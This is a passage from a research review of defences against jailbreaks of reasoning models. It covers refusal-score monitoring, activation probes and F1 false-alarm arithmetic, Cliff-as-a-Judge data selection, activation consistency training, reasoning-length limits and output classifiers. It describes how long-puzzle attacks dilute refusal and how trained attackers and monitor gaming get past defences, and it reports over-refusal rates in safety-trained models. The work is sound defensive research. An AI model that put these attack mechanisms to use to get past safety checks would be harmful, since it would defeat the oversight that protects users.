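where R is the refusal component and λ sets how much the penalty matters. The model might then learn to keep R high without refusing more often, since R is only an indicator of refusal. Developers would need to check the answers as well as the signal.

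The proposal to keep a model's attention on harmful text requires knowing which text is harmful. A system that could reliably find the harmful part of a disguised request could block the request instead. The proposal makes more sense for requests in their original wording, where the harmful part is easier to find, but many models already refuse those.

### Predicting an unsafe answer from the reasoning

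A measured version of the monitoring idea uses a probe instead of the refusal component. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) trained a simple classifier on activations from the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer would be safe. It worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and could make predictions before the reasoning ended. Monitors that read the text of the reasoning, such as GPT-4.1-nano, scored 18.9 points lower on average on a measure called F1:

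F1 = 2 × unsafe answers caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The chains of thought were 500 to 4,000 tokens long and came from safety benchmarks, so the result may not hold for long puzzles. A probe trained on reasoning about harmful requests might have little to detect while a model works on an unrelated puzzle.

F1 also depends on how common unsafe answers are. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of unsafe answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. If half the answers in a test are unsafe, its F1 is 0.92. If one in a thousand is unsafe, which may still be high for ordinary use, F1 falls to 0.03, and the monitor raises about 55 false alarms for every unsafe answer it catches. A company would therefore need a very low false-alarm rate before letting such a monitor block answers by itself.

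### Training on the largest refusal cliffs

Yin and colleagues turned their refusal cliff, the sudden drop in a refusal score just before the answer, into a way of choosing training examples. Their method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, gives each example a score:

misalignment score = I − I′

I is the refusal score during the reasoning, before the drop, and I′ is the score at the end. The difference between them is largest in examples where the model seems closest to refusing but then complies. From a set of 40,000 safety examples, the researchers chose the 700 with the largest difference and trained two small distilled models on them. Each cell in the table gives the Llama-8B result, then the Qwen-7B result.

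| Training examples | Attack success, JailbreakBench (%) | Attack success, WildJailbreak (%) | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| About 5,600, chosen by a language model | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
| 700 with the largest cliff | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

Using under 2% of the data, the method achieved most of the benefit of full training and lowered accuracy by about one point on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Attacks still succeeded two to six times as often as after full training, so the researchers' description of the results as "comparable" is a little generous.

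The comparison lacks an obvious control, 700 examples chosen at random. Even small sets of safety examples can work well. In the self-jailbreaking experiments, as few as 50 were enough for a model to refuse more than 95% of harmful benchmark requests. Using the cliff to select examples may therefore have helped less than it appears from the table. It also saves computation only in training, because scoring the examples still requires running the model on all 40,000.

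Yin and colleagues did not test their method against long puzzles. The method selects examples where refusal stays strong until the end of the reasoning, so it would suit the puzzle attack best if that attack also causes a sudden drop in refusal. It needs access to a model's activations, so only the developer could use it on a closed model.

The main results don't show how many harmless requests the trained models refused, and an accuracy test can't measure this. Fu and colleagues measured these refusals for SafePath and STAR-1, two safety-trained versions of the same Qwen-7B model. The original model wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 41.2% for SafePath and 36.4% for STAR-1. Despite these extra refusals, STAR-1 failed on almost half of the scattered requests, compared with about two thirds for the original model.

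### Training a model to see through rewording

If the puzzle attack succeeds mainly because the model doesn't recognise the reworded request, training should target the rewording. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested such a method on five open reasoning models. They paired harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests and trained each model to minimise

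loss = sum of ‖h(reworded) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h₀ is an activation in the original model, h is the matching activation in the model being trained, and the sum covers every layer at the last few tokens before the model starts writing. These tokens, typically about six, belong to the chat format, so they are the same for both prompts. The loss pushes the model to treat the disguised request as it already treats the plain one. The training used only about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 harmless prompts to limit side effects.

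On held-out HarmBench requests, existing jailbreak prompts succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five models. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded nearly every time against models without the defence, but almost never against three of the models with it. Trained attackers are a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts, and the puzzle attack also adapts to refusals.

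The defence also held when the researchers replaced a model's chain of thought with reasoning in which the undefended model had already agreed to help. So its effect can survive reasoning that favours compliance, at least in chains of ordinary length. Accuracy on MMLU, another test of general knowledge, fell by a few points, but this result also gives little information about how often the model wrongly refuses requests.

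Shah, Brinkmann and Angell cite Chain-of-Thought Hijacking but didn't test the defence against it. Such a test could also help explain why the attack works, because the training acts just before the reasoning starts. If the training stopped the attack at every puzzle length, failure to recognise the request would look like the main cause. If it stopped the attack with short puzzles but not with long ones, something during the reasoning must be weakening refusal.

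### Shorter reasoning

Limiting how long a model reasons is the most direct response to refusal dilution and saves computation, but it has worked poorly against other attacks. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) tested several defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro against an attack that steers the steps of the model's reasoning. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time. A length limit made the responses much less harmful but left the success rate at 90%. Safety reminders, less random output and a safety check also failed to stop the attack consistently. Combining defences lowered the rate to 60% but probably made the model less useful, an effect the paper did not measure.

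*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that on R1-Onevision, a reasoning model that accepts images, skipping the reasoning lowered the average attack success rate from 69% to 62%, and shortening it lowered the rate to 58%. These tests did not use long puzzles. Limiting reasoning could work better against long puzzles if length is what weakens refusal, but the puzzle attack succeeded on 72% of requests with GPT-5-mini even at minimal reasoning effort. A strict limit would also make a reasoning model worse at hard problems.

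### Separate classifiers

A company can also have a different model check the user's prompt, the answer or both. A classifier that reads only the final answer never processes the puzzle, so the puzzle can't dilute its harm detection in the way Zhao and colleagues propose. Checking the answer may also be easier than checking a disguised request, because in the experiments of Chua and colleagues a model's own harm signal returned as it wrote a harmful answer.

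Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier defence, a classifier that reads the whole conversation, which three of them helped develop. They consider such defences often too narrow and not designed for weaknesses in reasoning. This is a fair concern about a classifier trained on one kind of harm, but it is not a test result.

The safety check on Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably stop an attack on the model's reasoning, but in *Jailbreak-Zero*, a suspected filter rejected most of the attack prompts sent to GPT-5 at medium effort. Neither result involves a long puzzle or includes a rate of wrongly blocked requests. A classifier adds computation to every request it checks, and adds more when it has to read a long chain of thought.

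Harmful answers are hard to classify when they are written as puzzle solutions or fictional scenes, so a classifier could still miss them. Language models used as judges already miss many successful jailbreaks. A stricter classifier would catch more of them but would also block more people who only want help with a puzzle.

Researchers could measure both sides of this trade-off by running the puzzle attack with and without the classifier, then sending equally long puzzles with no harmful request and counting how many the classifier blocks. The first test is clearly feasible, since Liu and colleagues have already included the puzzle attack in tests of their own defence. The second would take much less work because it needs only harmless puzzles and no one has to search for a working prompt.
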